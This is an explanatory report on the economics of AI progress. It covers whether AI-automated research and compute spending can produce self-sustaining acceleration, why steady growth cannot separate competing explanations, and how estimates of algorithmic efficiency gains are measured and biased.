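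AI companies can also raise money for computing power before they earn the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. Most lenders wanted protection, and the chip company Broadcom largely guaranteed a large part of the chip debt, which carried 5.75 percent interest. A smaller part, which had no guarantee and ranked lower for repayment, carried 8.5 percent. In effect, the chips were financed on the expectation of future capabilities. Computing power can therefore grow before capability does and still be a result of AI's success, so the order in which the two rise doesn't show which one caused the other.

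Expectations can also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment projected through 2027 makes sense if firms foresee a possible boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. They warn that these firms risk bankruptcy if the boom doesn't come, and the loop would then reverse.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes this loop. Leaving out the effect of extra data, and writing rs for the loop gain as before, it becomes:

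rs + f + r · c · f > 1

Here f is the percentage by which spending on computing power rises when effective compute rises by one percent, and c is the percentage by which research effort rises when research compute rises by one percent. The second term covers money spent on larger training runs, and the third covers money spent on experiments and running AI researchers.

Suppose the research loop has a gain of 0.5, r is 1 and c is 0.5. The research loop would fade on its own, but the total gain passes 1 if f is above one-third. For an AI company, f might be about that high. Revenues in the industry have grown about 3-fold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. In that case, f would be 0.42 if better AI caused all the growth in revenue.

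For the whole economy, f is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years. With the same growth in effective compute, that makes f about 0.001. An AI company's growth can be self-reinforcing in a way the economy's isn't yet, but only while the company has room to grow within the economy.

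### How long spending can outgrow GDP

The room for AI spending to grow faster than the economy is shrinking. AI companies and their suppliers were on course to invest at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year during 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output, according to Epoch AI. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If AI spending keeps rising by 70 percent a year while world output grows by 5 percent, spending will reach a tenth of world output in about five years and exceed total world output in under ten.

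AI's share of GDP, like the share of people who work in research, can't rise forever. It is rising fast, and the cash to pay for AI is running short. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in that year's third quarter.

Computing power would keep growing for years after spending leveled off. Suppose the stock of computing power has just tripled in a year, and from then on spending stays flat, chips improve by 30 percent a year and nobody retires old ones. The stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, with growth then slowing toward 1.3-fold a year. But Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep a frontier laboratory's computing power growing 4-fold a year once the laboratory can no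 longer increase its share of the total. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research and economic loops in one semi-endogenous growth model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software gives chip designers better AI tools, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

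To check whether acceleration is self-sustaining, one makes a grid that lists everything that can accumulate, such as algorithms, data and chips, along both the side and the top. Each cell holds an elasticity that links how fast one item accumulates to the level of another. The grid's *dominant eigenvalue*, a single number computed from all the cells, measures the combined strength of the feedback loops. As Cunningham and colleagues restate the result, acceleration is self-sustaining if this number is above 1.

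A case with only two sectors, software and chip technology, shows why hardware research matters so much. Suppose spending on chips is constant, and the amount of AI labor depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by computing power per dollar. Growth then accelerates if the two sectors' loop gains add up to more than 1. If AI does all software research and r for software is 0.8, software contributes 0.8, which is too little to sustain acceleration alone. Now suppose AI takes over 5 percent of chip research, so that one percent more AI labor raises chip research effort by 0.05 percent. The chip figures of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5, so this small step adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05 and makes growth accelerate.

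Davidson and colleagues run a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. It starts with software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in the other sectors, and it reaches a singularity within six years. This timeline depends on the full automation of software research, so it is not a forecast from today.

How much the 5 percent adds depends on the returns to chip research. If r is 2.6, the estimate from counting only Intel's researchers, the chip sector in the two-sector case would add just 0.13, and the total of 0.93 would fall short. Returns could also drop as chips approach physical limits. Forethought expects current chip technology to improve only about 100-fold further, though it expects much more from new kinds.

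The two-sector case also assumes that more AI labor on a few tasks keeps helping even when people still do the rest. If chip research needs every task in fixed proportions, adding AI labor to 5 percent of them soon stops helping. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Even a loop above the threshold would not repeat many times in six years if discoveries about chips took years to reach data centers.

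### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

If AI were making the economy grow fast enough to keep paying for its chips, the effect should eventually appear in economic statistics, and Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for it. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace labor and other inputs. If replacement is easy enough, firms respond to cheaper computing by spending a growing share of their budgets on it, and the economy's growth rate rises toward the much faster growth rate of computing. If replacement is hard, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops adding much to growth, because labor, energy and materials limit output.

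The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of the simulations. Technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, the number of workers is constant, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25 (anything above 1 counts as easy replacement). Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. No machine does any research in this simulation, so Nordhaus's tests could all come out positive even if progress in computing were entirely exogenous.

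Nordhaus tested whether the economy was approaching a singularity, and most of the results were negative. He compared price and spending changes across 89 categories of consumer goods and services from 1929 to 2012. People generally spent less on the categories whose prices fell relative to others, so spending was not shifting toward the fastest-improving products. On the production side, the data moved in the opposite direction from four of the six predictions. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing rather than speeding up. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not come before 2100.

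The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of the six indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| Nordhaus's indicator, which should rise | Stanford's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Neutral, with no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Strong evidence |
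| Information capital's share of all capital | Mild evidence for computing equipment, strong for software and research |
| Capital relative to output | Dropped, because it could move either way |
| Ease of replacing labor with capital | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth missing from official accounts | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Of the 12 series that Stanford follows, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong readings are weaker than they sound, because Stanford compares recent data with a trend that it holds flat after 2010. A share that keeps rising as it did before can therefore count as strong evidence, and both strong series are shares continuing long upward trends.

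A software loop inside a few companies could run for some time without moving any of these figures, but a chip-production loop would be easier to detect. Stanford estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics ultimately goes to capital and how much to labor, across the whole supply chain. If factories could reproduce themselves without people, capital's share would be 100 percent. That share is currently flat or falling slightly.

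## Why steady growth cannot tell the explanations apart

Growing supplies of chips and people, problems that are still easy to solve, and help from AI can all produce the same smooth curve. Economists call this an *identification problem*. The explanations involve different causes but imply exactly the same data, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right. One line of algebra demonstrates the simplest case for AI research.

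### How AI's help can pass for easier research

With AI feedback included, the Jones law gives the speed of progress as

dA/dt = X^λ · A^(1−β+λs)

Suppose an observer has good figures for outside effort X and efficiency A, but none for AI's own contribution. The difficulty of finding improvements, β, and the strength of AI's help, s, affect these figures only through the exponent of A, where they appear together as β − λs. A larger s therefore has the same effect as a smaller β, so the observer cannot distinguish AI feedback of constant strength from ideas getting harder to find more slowly.

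The table gives a pair of cases that no record of X and A could separate.

| | AI doesn't help | AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| s | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exponent of A, 1 − β + λs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Returns to software research, r | 2 | 1 |
| Loop gain, rs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yearly growth of outside effort X | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth of efficiency A | 9-fold | 9-fold |

Cutting off the outside inputs wouldn't tell the explanations apart either. If X stops growing, efficiency rises 5.4-fold in the first year, about 3-fold in the second and 2.3-fold in the third, whether AI helps or not. If half the outside effort disappears overnight, the growth rate falls by 34 percent in both cases. The two columns describe the same equation, so any history of X leads to the same history of A under both.

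Self-sustaining acceleration is ambiguous too. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, λ was 0.6, β was 0.5 and AI did all the research. Growth would speed up in the same way without any AI if β were −0.1, meaning that each discovery made the next one slightly easier. The test that Cunningham and colleagues use can't separate these cases because it depends only on the sum of past discoveries' direct influence and their influence through AI. They note that in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct influence is far too weak to sustain acceleration. Acceleration with fixed inputs would therefore be good evidence of AI feedback, but only because of what economists know about other industries.

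The ambiguity may not matter to a forecaster who wants to know what happens when companies stop adding chips and people, since both columns give the same answer. But the columns agree only while β and s stay constant, and s is likely to rise as AI learns to do more of the work. If s rises from 0.5 to 0.75, β − λs halves, and steady growth goes from 9-fold to 81-fold a year. A forecaster who had assumed that AI doesn't help would have no reason to expect this, though they could still explain it afterwards by supposing that ideas had suddenly become easier to find.

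Measuring AI's help directly would separate the cases. Total research effort, including AI labor, triples every year if AI doesn't help and grows 9-fold if it does. If AI does help, leaving its labor out of the count also overestimates the returns to research. Comparing 9-fold growth in efficiency with 3-fold growth in people and chips gives an r of 2, when the true value is 1. In general, the mistake gives r/(1 − rs) instead of r. This mistake is hard to avoid at present, because Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on running AI for their own research.

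Taking AI away would also tell the explanations apart. Suppose efficiency has risen 100-fold since AI began to help, so that total research effort is ten times what people and chips would supply alone. Without AI, progress would drop at once from 9-fold to 1.7-fold a year, then recover towards 3-fold. If AI had never helped, removing it would not change the rate of progress. No company is likely to try this with its whole research program, though smaller experiments are possible.

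### Inputs that rise together

Even if nobody used AI for research, we could estimate only the ratio λ/β from steady growth, which isn't enough to forecast how quickly progress would slow if effort stopped growing.

A regression is the usual way to separate two influences. Here it would estimate how the growth of efficiency varies with effort when the level of efficiency is held fixed, and how it varies with the level of efficiency when effort is held fixed. The data must therefore include times when one was high and the other low. If both rise together every year, there are no such times, a problem statisticians call *multicollinearity*.

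Erdil and colleagues show how much information can be lost this way, using yearly figures for American productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014, 67 data points in all. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 points provide only about as much information as three would. The best estimates are 1.33 for λ, with a standard error of 0.82, and 5.42 for β, with a standard error of 2.51. The ratio of λ to β is much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only if we assume that λ is above zero. The data can't confidently rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no influence on productivity.

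Erdil and colleagues had more success with the chess program Stockfish. They measured research effort by the number of tests that its developers' shared platform completed each day, and that number didn't rise in step with the program's efficiency. They estimated a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and a β of 0.48 (standard error 0.07), and found fairly strong evidence that effort made a difference. The estimates still assume that effort caused progress and not the reverse. That assumption fails if contributors ran more tests when the project looked promising, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

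AI research looks more like the American economy than like Stockfish. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at leading laboratories grew 2- to 3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew about 3-fold. The world's stock of AI chips grew at a similar rate.

This also makes it hard to tell how much each input contributes. Suppose that the number of researchers and the amount of research compute both triple every year. Research effort then triples every year whether it depends on people with a weight of 0.9 and on compute with a weight of 0.1, or the reverse, so you can't infer the weights from its growth. But if compute stopped growing while the number of researchers kept tripling, effort would grow 2.7-fold a year with a weight of 0.9 on people and only 1.1-fold with a weight of 0.1.

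### Wright's law and Moore's law

Economists have faced the same problem in the history of manufacturing. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an airplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. Researchers have since applied *Wright's law* to many other products, often reasoning that people learn by doing. In this debate, *Moore's law* covers more than the doubling of transistors on a chip. It means that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much is made.

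The two laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law is correct, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying a lot of them, but if Moore's law is correct, the price will fall just as fast without the purchases.

Yet both fit perfectly when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and cost falls by 20 percent over the same period. Then "20 percent per doubling" and "20 percent every two years" describe the same numbers. More generally, if cost falls at rate m and cumulative production grows at rate g, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

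Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how often this happens in practice. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory. They then fitted six formulas to the data available at past dates and compared how well each one predicted later costs.

Wright's law forecast costs best, but Moore's law was close behind, even though the Wright's law forecasts had the advantage of using the actual later production figures. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponents that Nagy and colleagues estimated for Wright's law clustered tightly around Sahal's m/g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also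 found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

Nagy and colleagues tried Nordhaus's formula, which combines the two laws. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors in predicting later costs, so they dropped it from the comparison. They concluded that telling the laws apart would require enough cases in which production didn't grow exponentially, and their database had none. If solar panel production suddenly began to grow faster, for example, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict no change in how fast they fall.

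### When falling costs cause production

Cumulative production and cost can also move together because cheaper products sell better. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, includes this effect in a simple model. Cost falls at a rate a for reasons unrelated to production, and by b percent for each one percent rise in cumulative production. Demand grows at a rate d by itself, and by ε percent for each one percent fall in price. An analyst who credits the whole fall in cost to learning will measure a learning effect of

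(a + bd) / (d + aε)

when the true value is b.

Suppose nobody learns anything from production, so b is zero. Cost falls by 2 percent a year anyway, demand grows by 4 percent a year on its own, and each one percent fall in price raises sales by one percent. Production then grows by 6 percent a year, and the formula gives a learning effect of one-third. The analyst would report that cost falls by about 21 percent with every doubling of production, close to the 20 percent that Wright found for airplanes. If a government subsidized the product because of this estimate, the subsidy would not reduce its cost.

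Even if demand doesn't respond to price at all, the measured effect is b + a/d, which is still too high. A good test therefore needs production to change for reasons unrelated to cost and in a way that doesn't resemble a steady trend.

A strong correlation between computing power and capability could likewise arise because more computing power makes models more capable, or because more capable models bring in more money, which AI companies use to buy computing power.

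### Wartime production as a natural experiment

American military production in the Second World War nearly met both requirements. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used it to estimate how much of the fall in costs came from production experience and how much would have happened anyway.

Demand depended mainly on the war. Defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940, officials placed contracts according to twelve criteria, including price. By March 1942 they used only three, which put speed of delivery first and left out price. Costs may still have influenced demand somewhat, since the military could favor the cheaper of two similar planes and efficient suppliers could hope for further orders. But factories were running near full capacity, which limited the government's ability to choose the cheapest producers.

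Production also rose and fell instead of growing steadily. Ford began building its M-20 armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labor needed per car kept falling even after production dropped. This suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets: monthly labor hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and price indices for ten categories of War Department contracts. They estimated how much costs fell with cumulative production and how much with time alone. Cumulative production and time were still correlated, but less so than in most earlier studies.

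| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience (Wright's law) and the time trend (Moore's law) contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. If so, a government could speed up the fall by buying more, but by much less than a simple learning curve implies.

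The evidence is strongest for labor hours, where adding a time trend only slightly reduced the estimated effect of experience. In the other two data sets, it cut the effect by almost half. For contract prices, the effect disappeared when Lafond and colleagues gave each category its own trend. But labor hours can fall when a factory installs more machines, even if total cost falls much less. The results also depend on guesses about how much factories had produced before the war, though only implausible assumptions raised the time trend's share above about 70 percent.

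The time trend also includes more than the progress that would have happened in peacetime. In the labor data, it reduces hours per unit by about 23 percent a year, which is far too fast for ordinary economic progress. It includes every improvement over time that didn't depend on how many units of a particular product had been made, and the war effort probably caused much of that improvement. "Experience" is just as broad, because it includes any cause that grew along with a product's output. That may include research, for which Lafond and colleagues could find no monthly figures.

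A similar shock to AI would have to change the supply of chips for reasons unrelated to AI's progress, such as an earthquake that closed several chip factories. If researchers could track outside effort and efficiency through the disruption, they could estimate λ and β − λs separately instead of only their ratio, and so learn whether progress could keep accelerating with fixed outside inputs. But they still couldn't tell how much of the result came from AI's help and how much from ideas being easy to find, because both explanations imply the same response to any change in X.

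To tell the explanations apart, researchers need data on AI's own contribution, and at least one part of that contribution has recently departed from the common trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unlike wartime orders for armored cars, this increase was OpenAI's own choice, probably made because its models had become better at coding. If progress sped up over the same months, the extra use of AI could be a cause, a result, or both.

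## Separating better software from more training compute

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency, A, from a model's capability and the amount of compute used to train it, so mismeasuring either makes their estimate of A wrong. They can then mistake hardware growth for better software, or the reverse.

### Software progress as a residual

Economists measure technical progress in much the same way. They estimate how much growth extra machines and workers should have produced and credit the rest, called the *Solow residual*, to technology. In the AI version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, researchers take a measure of capability that would rise in proportion to training compute if software never improved, and divide it by training compute. They count any growth in this ratio as growth in A.

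Cunningham and colleagues find that models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher on the ECI. At that rate, an 8.6-fold increase in training compute would add 14 points, which is how much the best score rises each year. If training compute actually grows 4.5-fold a year, better software accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9.

This result depends heavily on how many points extra compute is assumed to add. If tenfold more compute added only 10 points, the same 14 points would match a 25-fold increase in compute, and the factor left for software would be 5.6.

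The residual includes everything other than training compute that raises scores, such as better training data or tuning a model to do well on benchmarks. But it misses some engineering work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as training runs spread over more of them. If the chips run at the same share of their top speed as last year, measured efficiency doesn't change, even though the larger run would have been impossible without that work.

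### From threefold to tenfold a year

Most later work builds on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied hundreds of language models released since 2012. They measured capability by *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A standard formula predicts loss from the number of adjustable values in the model, N, and the amount of training text, D:

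L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. To allow for software progress, Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more in later models:

effective N = N · e^(g_N · t), effective D = D · e^(g_D · t)

Here t is the release date. Fitting the formula to the data gives the growth rates g_N and g_D. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so A grows at a rate of g_N + g_D. By this estimate, A grew about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023.

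The method assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho calls that assumption clearly false and describes a critique by Parker Whitfill, who showed that it can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes too much of their lead to compute and too little to software. If developers use extra compute to make up for poor algorithms, the fit undervalues compute and overstates the contribution of software. The true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the 2024 estimate.

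A simpler approach is to choose a level of capability and track how much training compute models need to reach it. There are few models at any one level, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give a 244-million-fold gain.

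Aaron Scher used this approach in a forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A commenter objected that some of the models Scher started from, such as Grok 3, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could match them with much less compute, but much of that saving reflects the earlier models' inefficiency.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* bases its sixfold estimate on benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho's own best guess for the whole training process is tenfold. Ho's review also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

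| Estimate | Training covered | Yearly growth of A | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, simple regression | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct comparison of models | Mostly pretraining | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
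| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The rise in the central estimates from three to six and then to ten over two years isn't evidence that software progress sped up, because the ranges overlap almost entirely and the estimates measure different things. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve it in *post-training*, increasingly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. An estimate based on pretraining loss leaves out any gain from post-training.

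Those gains can be large. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares pretraining loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to a Chinese news report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the AECI. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and developers rarely publish how much, so outsiders can't tell how much of that 22-point gain came from better methods.

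Progress on pretraining loss can also speed up more than progress on capability scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores did not speed up by as much.

### Gains that depend on scale

If software efficiency (A) grows tenfold a year, it rose about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models don't look very different in design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of such gains by removing innovations and measuring how much each had contributed.

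They started with a small *Transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Innovation | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the model during training, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67-fold |
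| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Simpler normalization formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05-fold |

Combining the innovations saved less compute than these figures suggest. Undoing four of them together made the Transformer only 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicted a factor of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Even with the switch to Transformers from *LSTMs*, the networks language models commonly used before 2017, the total saving was only 7.9-fold at this small scale.

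Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower level. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later innovations hardly changed how performance scales.

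They used published formulas to calculate the effect of another improvement that depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but following the older one wastes more compute as training runs grow.

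Extending these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs:

- 352-fold from switching to Transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6-fold from everything else, including a published estimate for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each word

The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20-fold, less than Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

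Scale-dependent improvements can make A appear to grow even when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose a company adopts one innovation whose saving grows as compute^0.25, then increases its training compute 4-fold every year. Its measured efficiency rises by a factor of 4^0.25, or 1.41, each year, and 32-fold over ten years. The residual method attributes a fifth of the growth in effective compute to software, but measured efficiency stops growing if the company stops increasing its training compute.

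The result also depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so there is no progress relative to that baseline.

The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain because it applies to training runs with tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent lowers the total to 485-fold or raises it to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. The two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the total in every case. But Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with data or cover any innovations after 2023. Better-tuned LSTMs might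 also have narrowed the gap.

### Measuring progress at fixed compute

Scale dependence distorts comparisons with much older algorithms more than comparisons with recent ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their newest algorithms with those of the year before rather than with LSTMs. Last year's algorithms already include older scale-dependent improvements, so those mostly cancel out of the comparison.

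Some bias remains, as Davidson shows with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so A seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But the company should also test the 2026 algorithms with 10^25 operations. If they match what the 2025 algorithms achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, A has risen only 2.5-fold at fixed compute. Estimates of the returns to software research for a loop with a fixed supply of chips should use this lower figure. By Davidson's account, the correction is modest for companies' recent internal figures but could be much larger for estimates that span a decade.

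Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how misleading the residual could be:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, and better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 1,000 and T is 100, so capability is 10,000. Doubling A adds nothing. Doubling T raises capability to 40,000. The residual method divides C by T, so it would show algorithms becoming twice as efficient even though A hasn't changed. If AI research worked like this, even a large supply of AI researchers couldn't keep improving capabilities without more training compute.

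Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that growth in compute may have led researchers to algorithms that work best at large scale. Without that growth, researchers would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. A company that expects ten times more compute also has little reason to look for methods that suit today's budget. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI systems might instead learn to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this *directed technical change*, meaning that research follows whatever inputs are plentiful.

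Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, and asks why nobody has found them already. Cunningham and colleagues' reply suggests that few people with large budgets were looking. The 700-fold fall since 2019 in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is some evidence that such gains exist. It can't come from ever-larger training runs, because the target stayed the same while the runs shrank. But GPT-2 was small by today's standards, and savings that were easy to find at that scale may not exist at the frontier.

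### Better data

Much of the residual may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argued this in a 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. As Epoch AI summarizes the argument, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on it. Surge AI, a training data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

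For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

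If the two effects multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. Patel and Han compared old and new methods at the same scale, so none of this gain comes from more training compute. The small contribution from model recipes fits what Gundlach and colleagues found for small Transformers.

The balance may differ at the frontier. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also think the main value of better model designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which a small-scale experiment can't measure.

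Some gains that seem to come from data actually come from training compute that nobody counted. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the larger model's training compute. Counting only the small model's training would show a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but the small model couldn't have existed without the large one. Training on synthetic text from a larger model raises the same problem.

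Data progress could still be part of an AI feedback loop. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever works best.

### When outsiders overestimate compute

Estimating the residual also requires knowing how much compute developers used, which outsiders often have to guess. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

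One such guess appears in a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series used 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov concluded that some of these models probably used less than 10^26, which is less than a third of the earlier guess. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because Anthropic said only "most".

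Overestimating the compute behind new models makes software progress look too slow. Suppose a new model used twice as much compute as its predecessor, and matching it with the old methods would have taken 12 times as much as the predecessor used, so software improved 6-fold. An outsider who overestimates only the new model's compute by a factor of three will think that compute grew 6-fold and software improved 2-fold. If the outsider overestimates both models' compute by the same factor, the errors cancel.

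In the ECI example, the estimate for A depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. With 14 points of progress a year and a tenfold increase in compute worth 15 points, A grows 1.9-fold a year if training compute grows 4.5-fold, 4.3-fold if it only doubles, and 8.6-fold if it stays the same. Kaplan's statement makes the higher figures more plausible for Anthropic, but it gives a ceiling of 10^26 operations rather than a growth rate, and the compute behind successive models could have grown several-fold while staying below that ceiling.

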